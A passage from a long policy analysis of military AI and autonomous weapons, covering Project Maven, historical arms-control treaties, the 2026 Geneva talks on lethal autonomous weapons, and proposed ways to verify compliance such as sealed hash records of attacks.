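Maven is the clearest evidence against the claim that militaries field such systems only under wartime pressure. The Pentagon started it nine years before the war with Iran, developed it in exercises, and gave it to thousands of users before the first strike. India was also not at war when it deployed Akashteer, an AI-powered air-defence network, in 2024. Kreps says that India had not yet fully codified the procedures for using the system, which suggests that safeguards can lag behind in peacetime too.

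A defender of the claim could argue that Maven was not a peacetime project, because American forces were fighting in Afghanistan, Syria and Somalia in 2017 and Cukor's frustration came from earlier wars. This is a fair point, but it changes the claim. Those were limited wars abroad, which did not threaten the existence of the United States or force it to field anything by a particular date. If they count, the United States has been under wartime pressure for most of this century, and the claim no longer distinguishes rushed programmes from unhurried ones.

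A weaker version of the claim fits all three wars. Armed forces may develop and field AI at any time, but war makes them use it on a much larger scale and trust it with more. Lavender reportedly went from an aid for analysts to a source of tens of thousands of names. Delta became the shared map of a whole army, and Maven's users went from exercises to 1,000 targets in a day. Earlier tests may not cover use on that scale. For example, twenty soldiers who review targets carefully in an exercise may not do so when a president wants 1,000 strikes by the next morning.

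Time limits differed greatly between the wars. Russia chose when to invade Ukraine, and Hamas chose when to attack Israel, whereas the United States and Israel chose the date of their attack on Iran. A shortage of time before the first strikes on Iran was therefore at least partly their decision. They had military reasons for a sudden, overwhelming first day, including the hope of paralysing Iran's forces before they could respond. But the school had been visibly separate from the base for about nine years.

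The decision to make Maven permanent in the American military also rested on a plan that predated the war. On 9 March 2026, nine days after the Minab strike, Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that Maven would become a program of record, meaning a permanent programme with its own place in the budget. As quoted by CSIS, he justified the decision by a long-standing plan to connect the command systems of all the services, which the Pentagon had been pursuing since 2019.

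## Treaties agreed before a war and whether they hold

Governments that fear each other's progress in weapons can agree on limits while still at peace. In the earlier example, a defence minister cut ten months of drone trials to two after analysts reported that a rival would soon field a similar drone. A treaty binding both countries might have removed the reason for the cut. It is harder to know whether the treaty would hold once war had started or looked likely, but four older agreements provide some evidence.

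### How a treaty could protect time for testing

A treaty could ban or limit a weapon, so that neither country gains by rushing it into service. It could instead allow the weapon but require both countries to complete certain tests and keep some human control over attacks. If the rival also had to finish ten months of trials, the minister could do the same without falling behind.

In the two-state illustration, a state's payoff was 4 higher if it fielded early, whatever its rival did. Under a treaty, the state will test instead if the penalty for breaking the treaty, such as sanctions, multiplied by the chance of detection is more than 4. If the penalty is 10, the chance of detection has to be above 40%.

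If a war then begins and the advantage of fielding first doubles from 10 to 20, fielding early becomes better by 14, and a penalty of 10 is too small to deter it even if detection is certain. Both governments could sign the treaty in good faith, keep it through ten years of rivalry and abandon it in the first week of the war.

A treaty holds more easily in the version of the game where fear drives the decision, because it needs no penalty, only a way for each state to check on the other.

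Minimum testing requirements are also hard to write. No binding standards govern how states design, validate or deploy military AI, according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025). The paper adds that if developers keep adjusting a model to suit one test setting, it may get worse in others, even those in its training data. A treaty with a fixed, published list of test conditions would encourage this kind of adjustment, so testers would have to add conditions the developers had not seen.

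### Submarines and gas in the Second World War

In the London Protocol of 1936, the main naval powers agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship until the passengers and crew were in a place of safety. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather was good enough and land or another ship was near. The rule did not apply to ships that resisted or persistently refused to stop. Germany joined within weeks, and more than 40 states had accepted the rules by 1939.

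The rules took away the submarine's main advantage, surprise. A submarine that surfaced to stop a merchant ship was slow and fragile, and a single gun on the ship could sink it. The submarine also had no room for the ship's crew if it rescued them.

A German submarine sank the liner Athenia without warning on 3 September 1939, the day Britain entered the war. Germany dropped its remaining restrictions in stages over the following year. The United States dropped the rules all at once, within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, when Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. The historian Joel Holwitt, in *"Execute against Japan"* (2009), traced the order to planning by American officers earlier in 1941, while the country was still at peace. American submarines went on to sink more than half of the merchant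 tonnage that Japan lost, despite faults in their Mark 14 torpedoes.

After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the submarine rules. It did not base his sentence on those breaches, partly because the American admiral Chester Nimitz had testified in writing that the submarines he commanded had fought the same way.

The American submarine force had trained mainly to attack warships, so its captains had little practice in the campaign they actually fought. A treaty on drones could have a similar side effect. If it required an operator to confirm every target, an army might abandon that rule in a war without ever having tested how its drones behaved without confirmation.

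The limits on gas have a better record. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but not its production or storage, and many states reserved the right to use gas if an enemy did so first. Britain, Germany and the United States all held large stocks during the Second World War, and none of them used gas as a weapon on the battlefield. (Germany did murder millions of people with gas in its death camps.)

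Fear of retaliation probably explains this better than the treaty does. Italy had ratified the protocol but used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan, which had signed without ratifying, used gas in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975, yet President Roosevelt promised in 1943 that it would use gas only if an enemy used it first. Gas was also impractical for fast-moving armies, which would have to cross the ground they had contaminated.

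The protocol still helped because its rule was simple. It banned any use of gas, so the victim of a gas attack would know within minutes that the rule had been broken. By contrast, the victim of an attack by a badly tested drone might never learn that the drone's maker had skipped the trials.

### Blinding lasers and landmines

In October 1995, states agreed to ban laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. The ban is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which governments now discuss autonomous weapons. Some armies were close to having such lasers. The Pentagon cancelled a portable system that month, and a Chinese company had offered one for sale at arms fairs earlier in the year. The protocol took effect in July 1998 and has more than 100 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. No army is confirmed to have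 brought blinding lasers into wide use since.

The ban on blinding lasers is the best precedent for a rule adopted before the weapon arrives, but it didn't require armies to give up much. They could still use lasers to measure distance, guide bombs and dazzle people temporarily, and they had many other ways to stop an enemy soldier. No government has yet faced a war in which blinding lasers would have made much difference to its survival.

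Five countries had left the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty by the end of February 2026, although none of them was at war. The treaty bans the use, production, storage and transfer of anti-personnel mines. More than 160 states joined, though the United States, Russia and China did not. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving because the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown. Finland announced in April that it also intended to leave.

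These withdrawals were legal. The treaty lets a member leave six months after giving notice, which the five governments did. But if the member is at war when the six months end, it stays bound until the war is over. This clause should stop states from dropping the rule during a war. It also means a country that thinks it may need mines has to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine, already at war, announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not provide for suspension.

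A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same choice. A clause like this one might lead nervous members to leave during a period of rivalry, when the treaty would be protecting their tests, but without it they could leave in the first week of a war.

### Why some of the rules held

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of CNAS compared many past agreements in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). They concluded that an agreement's success depends on whether states want a limit and can make it work. States are more likely to want one if a weapon seems horrible and has little military value. They are more likely to make it work if the line between what is allowed and what is forbidden is clear, if they can tell whether others are complying, and if only a few countries need to take part.

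| Rule | Military value given up | Clarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines, 1936 | Very high against countries that depended on shipping | Clear, but dangerous for crews to follow | Germany dropped it in stages, the United States within hours |
| Gas, 1925 | Limited if the enemy could retaliate | Very clear | Held between the best-armed powers, failed in Ethiopia and China |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low | Fairly clear, but depends on the designer's purpose | Has held, without a hard test |
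| Landmines, 1997 | Moderate, and higher for Russia's neighbours | Very clear | Five European states left before any war of their own |

Military value is the explanation that best fits these results. The submarine rules were clear and nearly every naval power had accepted them, but states still broke them. This explanation is circular if the only evidence that a weapon was valuable is that states broke the rule against it. But the submarine's value was known beforehand, because German submarines had come close to cutting off Britain's supplies in 1917. A weapon's military value can also change even if the weapon doesn't. Landmines were much the same in 2025 as in 1997, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised their military value.

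Four cases can't establish a general law, but they suggest which rules on AI weapons would be hardest to keep in wartime. A rule that an operator must confirm every target resembles the submarine rules. It is easy to follow in peacetime, but it could make a drone useless whenever the enemy jams the radio link. A minimum testing requirement delays a weapon by some months before fielding and doesn't restrict it afterwards, so an army at war would have no reason to regret the tests it had finished. The pressure to skip testing would come with new weapons and software updates, which the army would want within days.

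### The text agreed in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any party can block a proposal. In 2023 the parties asked a group of governmental experts to write a "set of elements" for a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding.

The group met for 30 days over three years and officially adopted its report on 4 September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week. The delegates finished in the early hours of 5 September, having "stopped the clock", a diplomatic custom used when talks overrun a deadline.

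Delegates agreed for the first time on a working description of a lethal autonomous weapon system. In a session the United Nations transcribed on 4 September, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded that they should read the description as depending on what a system can do, not on what it was designed for. A drone with both an autonomous and an operator-controlled mode would therefore seem to be covered even if the army intended to use only the operator-controlled mode. The American directive would exempt the same drone from the senior review.

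For groups of targets, In den Bosch distinguished a formation that soldiers have identified from a whole class such as "tanks", much as the American directive does.

The text requires "control and human judgment" over these weapons so that their users comply with the law of armed conflict, and it affirms that responsibility can't pass to a machine. It doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Italy's delegate said that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, and Türkiye stated for the record that it did not read the text as requiring constant direct control. A commander could probably release a drone into one valley for 20 minutes, without approving each attack, and still comply.

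On testing, the text is much weaker than the drafts that preceded it.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Agreed text |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Required | Removed |
| New legal review after a system changes | Included | Removed |
| Changes to targets or mission | Only a human may make them | Removed |
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | More general restrictions |
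| The weapon's expected effects | States should ensure that people understand them | It must be possible to understand them |

The change in the last row is small but important. Under the new wording, it is enough that people can understand the weapon, because actual understanding is difficult to ensure, as In den Bosch explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). People could also have understood Patriot's behaviour in 2003, and John Hawley had understood it for years, but the crews had not.

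The agreed text includes measures to reduce risks, including bias, at various stages of a weapon's life. But France's delegate listed the technical characteristics of tests among what was still missing. The text does not specify how many trials a weapon needs, in which conditions, or how often it may fail, so an army could comply after 60 trials or 6,000. Even the earlier drafts left room for weak testing. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, had cautioned against relying on tests in "realistic simulations".

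Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) attributes the weaker wording to Russia, the United States and some other states. The American position is a little odd, because the Pentagon's directive is stricter on these points than the text American diplomats accepted. The directive requires realistic tests, as well as new approvals when algorithms change. The United States may object less to the tests than to an international obligation to carry them out.

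### What governments want and why

The United States argues that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that experts should work out in more detail how it applies. Its delegate told the September meeting that the group had run out of time to agree when states should review modified systems. The delegate proposed subgroups of specialists and voluntary exchanges in which states would describe their own practice. The Associated Press reports, in a story carried by WFTV, that the United States, like other leading developers, wants fewer restrictions. The proposed exchanges would suit the version of the game in which states rush out of fear, because each side would learn something about how the other tests.

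Russia holds that existing law is enough to govern autonomous weapons and sees no convincing argument for further restrictions. It also claims that these weapons could reduce harm in war and that each state should decide how people control them. Russia is using drones extensively in Ukraine, so a new restriction could affect it immediately.

Existing law may well make an attack on an ambulance illegal, but it does not protect time for testing, because the legal review it requires has no minimum number of trials.

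Israel also opposes binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters. In September its delegate praised the expert group but stressed that the group's report did not settle what kind of agreement should follow. In 2018 Israel joined the United States, Russia, South Korea and Australia in opposing work on a treaty because they wanted to explore the possible benefits of these weapons, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Majority call for a new ban treaty to retain human control* (2018).

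China's position is less clear. In September its delegate said only that China supported developing rules within the convention and wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone. By November it was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which relays The Guardian. One explanation is China's narrow definition of an unacceptable weapon. Its 2022 working paper applied that label only to a weapon with several extreme features at once, including that nobody can stop it and that it can develop beyond what people expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would barely restrict China. Simmons-Edler and colleagues criticise such definitions because they leave out most of the systems that armies have or will soon have.

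LB.ua reported that Ukraine supported a protocol or was willing to accept one, despite its own interest in autonomous drones. The report does not give Ukraine's reasons. People still fly most Ukrainian drones, and manufacturers expect a human to keep the decision to strike, so a protocol might not restrict Ukraine much now. But Ukraine also belonged to the landmine treaty until it wanted mines, so its support in Geneva is weak evidence of what it would do if it began losing battles because of a protocol.

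The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, because users can't obey the law if they can't foresee what a weapon will hit. In its working paper, the ICRC (2026) also proposes limiting the targets of other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A house that soldiers are using would not qualify. This limit would make testing easier because there would be far fewer kinds of target to cover.

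ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric made an argument close to the peacetime claim in a May 2025 speech, *Preserving human control over the use of force*, warning that the time to regulate these weapons before they are in widespread use was "rapidly shrinking". Just before the November conference, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots similarly called for negotiations to be limited to one year, arguing that armies find it harder to give up a weapon once it is part of their normal practice (Human Rights Watch, 2026). The record of the laser ban supports them, though the landmine withdrawals show that states can return to a weapon they had given up.

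Singapore made the best argument against rushing into a treaty. Its delegate agreed that many would consider a binding treaty the gold standard, but said it would hardly be effective unless the states that build these weapons joined.

### The November conference

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol, with the expert group's text as a starting point. They wanted to finish within a year. The convention's Review Conference, held every five years, considered the proposal in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026.

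Russia's procedural objections led to some formal sessions being cancelled, diplomats said in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Diplomats also told The Guardian that the Russian delegation had dragged out the talks in bad faith, while the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept. In September, Russia had promised to work constructively on a new mandate. The United States asked for five more years, according to HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, which reposts a German news report.

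The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, and in 2028 it will recommend whether the instrument should be binding. The conference's Swiss president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the mandate uses a weaker verb than "negotiate" because some delegations rejected that word.

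Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But the group still works by consensus, so the states that resisted a binding text in November can resist it again in 2028.

Reports differ on whether some middle-sized powers opposed a binding agreement. The Guardian, as relayed by РБК-Україна, listed Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye as opponents, but Germany's foreign ministry said it was willing to negotiate a binding protocol and would also accept an alternative that could win consensus. France had said much the same in September. Both governments probably preferred an agreement that included the major powers to a stronger one that did not.

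The timetable is a problem even if the talks succeed. The laser protocol took two years and nine months to enter into force after states adopted it. If states adopted a binding protocol on autonomous weapons at the end of 2028 and ratified it at the same speed, it would take effect around September 2031. The Pentagon's new command for autonomous warfare is due to start work by October 2027, and the US Army wants several kinds of autonomous system by fiscal 2028. The protocol would take effect after those systems entered service, so its members would have to retest or exempt them.

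### Declarations without legal force

Governments have also made non-binding promises about military AI. In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. These states undertake to test military AI rigorously for well-defined uses throughout its life, and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is more specific about testing than the 2019 principles, but neither China nor Russia has endorsed it.

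A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has lost support from the largest powers. The United States and China both backed the statement from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the next one, in Seoul in 2024. Neither country signed in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, where only 35 of the 85 countries present did. The three documents differ, so the number of signatures depends partly on what each text says. But it is a bad sign that the two main rivals no longer endorse even a non-binding text.

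The United States and China may still prefer to talk to each other directly. РБК-Україна reported that American officials said Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed human control over autonomous weapons at the Asia-Pacific summit in November 2026.

A declaration has no penalties, so it can't change the decision of a state that gains by fielding a system early no matter what its rival does. It could help a state that cuts its tests only out of fear of its rival, if it believes the rival's promise. It may also help officials inside a government, such as a tester who wants another month of trials and can point to the country's public commitment.

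### A treaty outside the consensus rule

Supporters of a treaty could stop waiting for consensus, as supporters of the landmine ban did. After the CCW produced only limited rules on mines in 1996, Canada invited willing states to write their own treaty, which opened for signature 14 months later. A similar group of states agreed on a ban on cluster munitions in 2008.

The UN General Assembly is another possible forum, because it decides by vote. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). In October 2026 one of its committees approved a call to negotiate an instrument, with the support of 163 states. But voting for a resolution is a much smaller commitment than joining a treaty. At the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted just over 95 countries in favour of a treaty, Anews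 reported.

South Africa wants a treaty but opposes moving the talks, because separate forums could deepen divisions between states. India and South Korea also warned against splitting the work. The current forum at least keeps American, Russian and Chinese specialists discussing the same text.

A treaty among willing states could set much stricter rules than the Geneva text, including minimum tests. It might also influence countries that stayed out. If a hundred governments refused to buy drones that had not passed those tests, manufacturers in the United States, Israel and Türkiye would have a commercial reason to run the tests.

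But such a treaty would do little to reduce the fear that leads governments to cut tests. American planners would learn nothing new about Chinese testing, and neither country would have promised the other anything. Members with a dangerous neighbour outside the treaty would be in a worse position. Finland and the Baltic states gave up landmines while Russia kept them, and they changed their minds when they thought they might have to fight. They would have the same reason to leave a treaty on autonomous weapons if Russia again refused to join.

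## Verifying limits on autonomous weapons

Two drones of the same model can have the same camera, processor, radio and warhead, yet one attacks a vehicle only after an operator approves, while the other attacks any tank it finds. They differ only in their software, which a technician with a laptop could change in minutes. A foreign inspector could not tell the drones apart by looking at them. Even if the army let the inspector read the software, it could load a different version within an hour.

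Before a government signs a treaty that limits autonomous weapons, it will want to know how anyone could check that its rival was complying. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, points out that autonomy may be just a setting on a drone that a person normally controls, in which case nobody has to load new software to make the drone autonomous.

### What an inspector could observe

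The answer depends on what the treaty limits.

| What the treaty limits | What an inspector could observe | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Possession of armed drones | Guns, bomb bays and numbers at declared bases | Hide drones, or arm unarmed ones later |
| Capability to attack without a person | Processors, radio links, perhaps some software | Load new software after the inspection |
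| Use in a particular attack | Reaction speed, wreckage, records of the attack | Fake the record, or use undeclared drones |
| Skipping agreed tests | Trials, recordings of trials, the software version tested | Invent trials, or field a different version |

A total ban on armed uncrewed vehicles would be the easiest to check, because most have no room for a crew and their weapons are visible from outside. But according to Altmann's *Verification Is Possible* (2024), about 40 countries already have armed uncrewed aircraft and will not give them up soon. Small drones are also hard to count, since a soldier can arm a camera drone by strapping a grenade to it.

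Capability is the hardest to check. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, observes that a drone with no cockpit and no radio link is presumably autonomous. But a drone that has a radio link may be able to operate without it. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, suggests looking for AI chips, which are processors designed for the calculations AI models perform. Kallenborn treats the absence of such a chip as strong evidence that a drone is not autonomous. Mittelsteadt is more cautious, because an ordinary processor may be enough for a small drone. Looking for chips should therefore work better on large, expensive weapons than on the cheap ones that armies use by the thousand.

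Inspectors could also detect powerful autonomous weapons by looking for trials, since these weapons probably need long tests in fully autonomous mode, which would be difficult to hide. But if a ban is enforced this way, a state that intends to cheat has a reason to skip the trials, and any weapon it then uses in a war will be badly tested. A treaty that allowed the weapons but required trials would give states a reason to test them.

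After an attack, investigators can check whether the drones reacted faster than a person could, or whether there were too many for the available operators to control. They can also examine wrecks, since a drone with no means of receiving commands almost certainly acted autonomously. Kallenborn acknowledges that military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and that a mass of drones following pre-programmed routes can look like an autonomous swarm.

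A case from Libya shows how inconclusive such evidence can be. In March 2021 a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone in this way but acknowledged that Turkish weapons could have the technology. Three years later, Altmann could say only that someone may have used an early autonomous weapon there.

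### Sealed records of attacks

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed checking, after an attack, that a person had ordered it. They accept that nobody can prove a drone has no autonomous mode, because its software can be changed. Both belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want a ban on autonomous weapons.

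Their method relies on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. In Mittelsteadt's example, a common hash function turns the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis into 64 characters. Changing one letter of the text would produce a completely different code, and nobody can work back from the code to the text. A state can therefore hand over the hash of a secret recording without revealing the recording's contents. If the state later alters the recording, the hash will no longer match.

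With the details that Altmann added in 2024, the procedure has six steps:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The recording runs from just before the operator selects a target until shortly after the order to attack.
2. A "glass box" at the station stores the recording's hash and the time. The box gets its name from its hardware and software, which all parties to the treaty can examine.
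3. The station sends this code to another glass box on the weapon, which also logs the moment of firing and a hash of the weapon's own data.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the codes on regular visits or over a secure link, and check that the boxes work.
5. Months later, though probably not much more than a year, the organisation asks for the original recordings of some attacks. It chooses them at random or because something about the attack looked suspicious.
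6. The organisation recalculates the hashes. If they match, nobody has altered the recordings. It also checks that the order came before the shot and that the weapon's box received the station's code, which shows that the two were in contact.

Until the organisation asks for a recording, it holds only hashes, so a thief who broke into its database would find only meaningless characters. The weapon's design and software stay secret throughout. An opened recording would still reveal some details, such as the camera's quality, but by then these should be too old to affect the fighting.

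The organisation could catch frequent violations by opening a few hundred recordings. If drones had chosen their own targets in 1% of a state's recorded attacks, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one of those attacks. Sampling is much less likely to catch a state that breaks the rule only in one decisive battle. If 1,000 of three million attacks were autonomous, the same sample would have only about a 10% chance of including one. The organisation would then have to rely on suspicious signs, such as a swarm that split into more groups than its operators could have controlled.

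A matching hash also doesn't prove that the original recording was accurate. A state could stage the video or have a computer issue the "operator's" commands. It could also keep some drones outside the scheme, though an enemy who recovered the wreck of one would have evidence of the cheating. Altmann says researchers still need to systematically study ways of cheating and to develop and test the boxes.

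Most of the drones used in the war in Ukraine destroy themselves when they attack, along with any data recorder on board. Altmann proposes that such drones send their data to the control station before impact, but jamming often cuts the link in the last part of the flight. The station could still seal a record of the pilot choosing a vehicle, but that record would not show whether the drone hit that vehicle or something beside it, such as an ambulance.

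Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks. This is plausible for large aircraft, but less obvious for an army that uses thousands of cheap drones a day and would have to register each one.

Even without a treaty, the recordings would give commanders the means of tracing mistakes that Kreps wanted them to have.

### Limits on what inspectors can see

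Older agreements on conventional weapons mostly limited things that inspectors could count or measure. European states, the United States and Canada agreed to exchange photographs of their main types of weapon, along with the weight and gun calibre of their tanks, under the now-defunct Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and the Vienna Document, which is still valid. Altmann proposes extending this exchange to uncrewed weapons and adding their size. He would also require states to accept inspections of bases and observers at exercises.

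For example, two rivals might agree to keep no more than 200 armed drones heavier than 100 kilograms each, limit the explosive each one carries, and fly none of them within 50 kilometres of a disputed border. Inspectors could weigh the drones and count them in their hangars, and radar could monitor the border strip. These checks would not show which drones choose their own targets, but the agreement would limit the damage a badly tested drone could do and make it less likely that a malfunction at the border starts a war. Either side could still evade the cap on numbers by building 10,000 drones that weigh 90 kilograms each.

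Observers at an operational test could learn more about testing itself by counting flights and noting whether the range had snow, a mock enemy or any civilian vehicles. But the host might use its best crew and a special version of the software. Mittelsteadt proposes that inspectors keep a hash of a weapon's code so that they can tell later whether its owner has changed it. If they took one hash at the test and another from a drone in a depot, a mismatch would show that the army had fielded different software from the version it tested. Nobody would have to read the code, but an army that updated its software every few weeks would have to declare each version and the trials behind it.

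An army could also seal the recordings of its trials as it makes them. Suppose it claims the 2,995 flawless trials needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, but has invented a fifth of them. An inspector who asked for 14 recordings at random would have a 96% chance of picking at least one invented trial, but would still have to recognise it as a fake.

The least intrusive measure is an exchange of test procedures. Each state would describe its test conditions, how it counts failures and which changes lead it to retest, without disclosing any results. This wouldn't need a treaty and could come under the "other possible measures" on the Geneva expert group's agenda for 2026 (United Nations, 2026). Fujimoto and Benz (2026) suggest in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that such confidence-building measures may suit the present better than binding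 limits, because governments are still working out what they want from military AI. The weakness is that a state can describe an excellent procedure without following it.

### Openness and military secrecy

An honest report of a weapon's test results can also show an enemy how to defeat it. If the report shows that a drone misses tanks under netting, the enemy will cover its tanks with netting. A state therefore has good reason to hide the results that would best prove it had tested carefully. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that states are reluctant to reveal the full extent of their capabilities even under treaties with inspections.

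| Measure | What it tells a rival about compliance | What the rival could exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of test procedures | What the state says it does | Very little |
| Hashes of software | Whether the fielded version is the tested one | Almost nothing |
| Observed exercises | Whether tests take place, and on what scale | Tactics and sensor range |
| Opened recordings of attacks | Whether a person gave the order | Camera quality and choice of targets |
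| Full test results | How reliable the weapon is | The conditions in which it fails |
| Inspection of software | What the weapon can do that day | Its design and security flaws |

Hashes offer the best trade-off in the table, because they provide a useful check on whether two things are the same while revealing almost nothing else. However, they can't show whether either one is safe.

As a compromise, Mittelsteadt proposes opening only the software that controls the use of force to inspectors. The rest, including the operating system, would stay closed, and inspectors would assume that it might contain AI. A small program, which he calls a checkpoint, would sit between the closed software and the weapon. Inspectors would read the checkpoint's code to confirm that only a person could give an order to fire.

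This suits a drone that launches missiles. A drone that crashes into its target attacks by steering and has no separate firing step, so inspectors would have to examine the circuit that arms its warhead instead. Mittelsteadt concedes that most of today's weapons aren't built with such divisions and that opening any part of one adds some risk of hacking. The owner could also replace the checkpoint after the inspectors left, so Mittelsteadt combines the checkpoint with hashes.

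### The objection that software limits cannot be verified

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable" but recommended looking for technical ways to check compliance. According to Fujimoto and Benz, nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that other experts can confirm, but no accepted method can show in advance that an AI model won't behave dangerously.

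Gubrud and Altmann concede that the objection is correct about capability, but reply that a treaty can require human control of every attack and verify that instead. This doesn't help a government that wants to know in advance what its rival's drones will do, because the rival could turn off human control on the first day of a war. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, wanted to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively". Records that stay sealed for months would come too late to meet that standard in a war as short as the 38-day American campaign in Iran. They would deter only a government that worried about the consequences after the war.

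Some past agreements worked even though inspectors could learn only part of what they wanted to know. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. As Fujimoto and Benz describe, inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, with little disruption to the bases. This method required a physical difference that was hard to fake, access to the missiles and an instrument that both sides accepted. Software has no comparable physical signature, so states would have to build something measurable into their drones, such as a glass box or a separate arming circuit.

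States also regularly respect some bans that have no inspections, such as those on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. But those weapons have little military value, and autonomous drones will probably have more. The landmine treaty relies heavily on a monitoring group run by campaigners, who can document mines in the ground but would have trouble documenting a drone's settings.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a warning because it has never had a formal inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme while belonging to it. Fujimoto and Benz blame the lack of inspections on the number of governments and companies involved, the spread of research skills, and the overlap between civilian and military work. All three problems also apply to military AI, and Fujimoto and Benz expect software to be even harder to inspect.

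The nuclear record is more encouraging. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that the strongest widely used verification system for each of three kinds of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure, although weaker predecessors had significant ones. However, successful cheating would not appear in the record, and these systems took decades to develop.

Several checks that are each too weak to deter a violation can be strong enough together. In the earlier treaty example, a penalty of 10 deterred early fielding only if the chance of detection was above 40%. If three independent checks each have a 20% chance of detecting a violation, the chance that at least one detects it is about 49% (1 − 0.8³). This calculation holds only if the checks are independent, and a state that can fool one inspector may be able to fool them all.

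### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent research on verifying AI agreements concerns data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, describes six largely independent ways to check what a large data centre is doing. Three use technology: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. Much of the technology does not exist yet or has not been tested against a serious attempt to defeat it.

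These methods cover AI work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Baker and colleagues note that much smaller efforts may often be enough for narrow military uses, such as recognising tanks. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that, as the computing needed for a violation falls, inspectors would lose track of hidden computing sites first. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 high-end chips. They may miss smaller sites, and an army could train a drone's recognition software in an ordinary office building.

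Fujimoto and Benz are more hopeful about limits on computing power. They suspect that computing power is more closely tied to risk in military AI than in AI generally, and they call for research to find out. The link seems doubtful for drones, because the decision to attack may come from a very small model.

Other proposals have the same focus on data centres or chips, but some of their methods could be adapted:

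- *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a computing cluster as evidence of how its owner used it. The idea resembles the glass box, but it would need a different design to work on a drone.
- *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) includes live video tours in which an auditor directs the camera, to confirm that exported chips are where their owner claims. A foreign inspector could tour a test range in the same way.
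- *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable now, though it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. The same is true of inspections at drone bases.
- *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 ways to check limits on research into the most advanced AI. An army that builds drones with existing methods would not break such limits.

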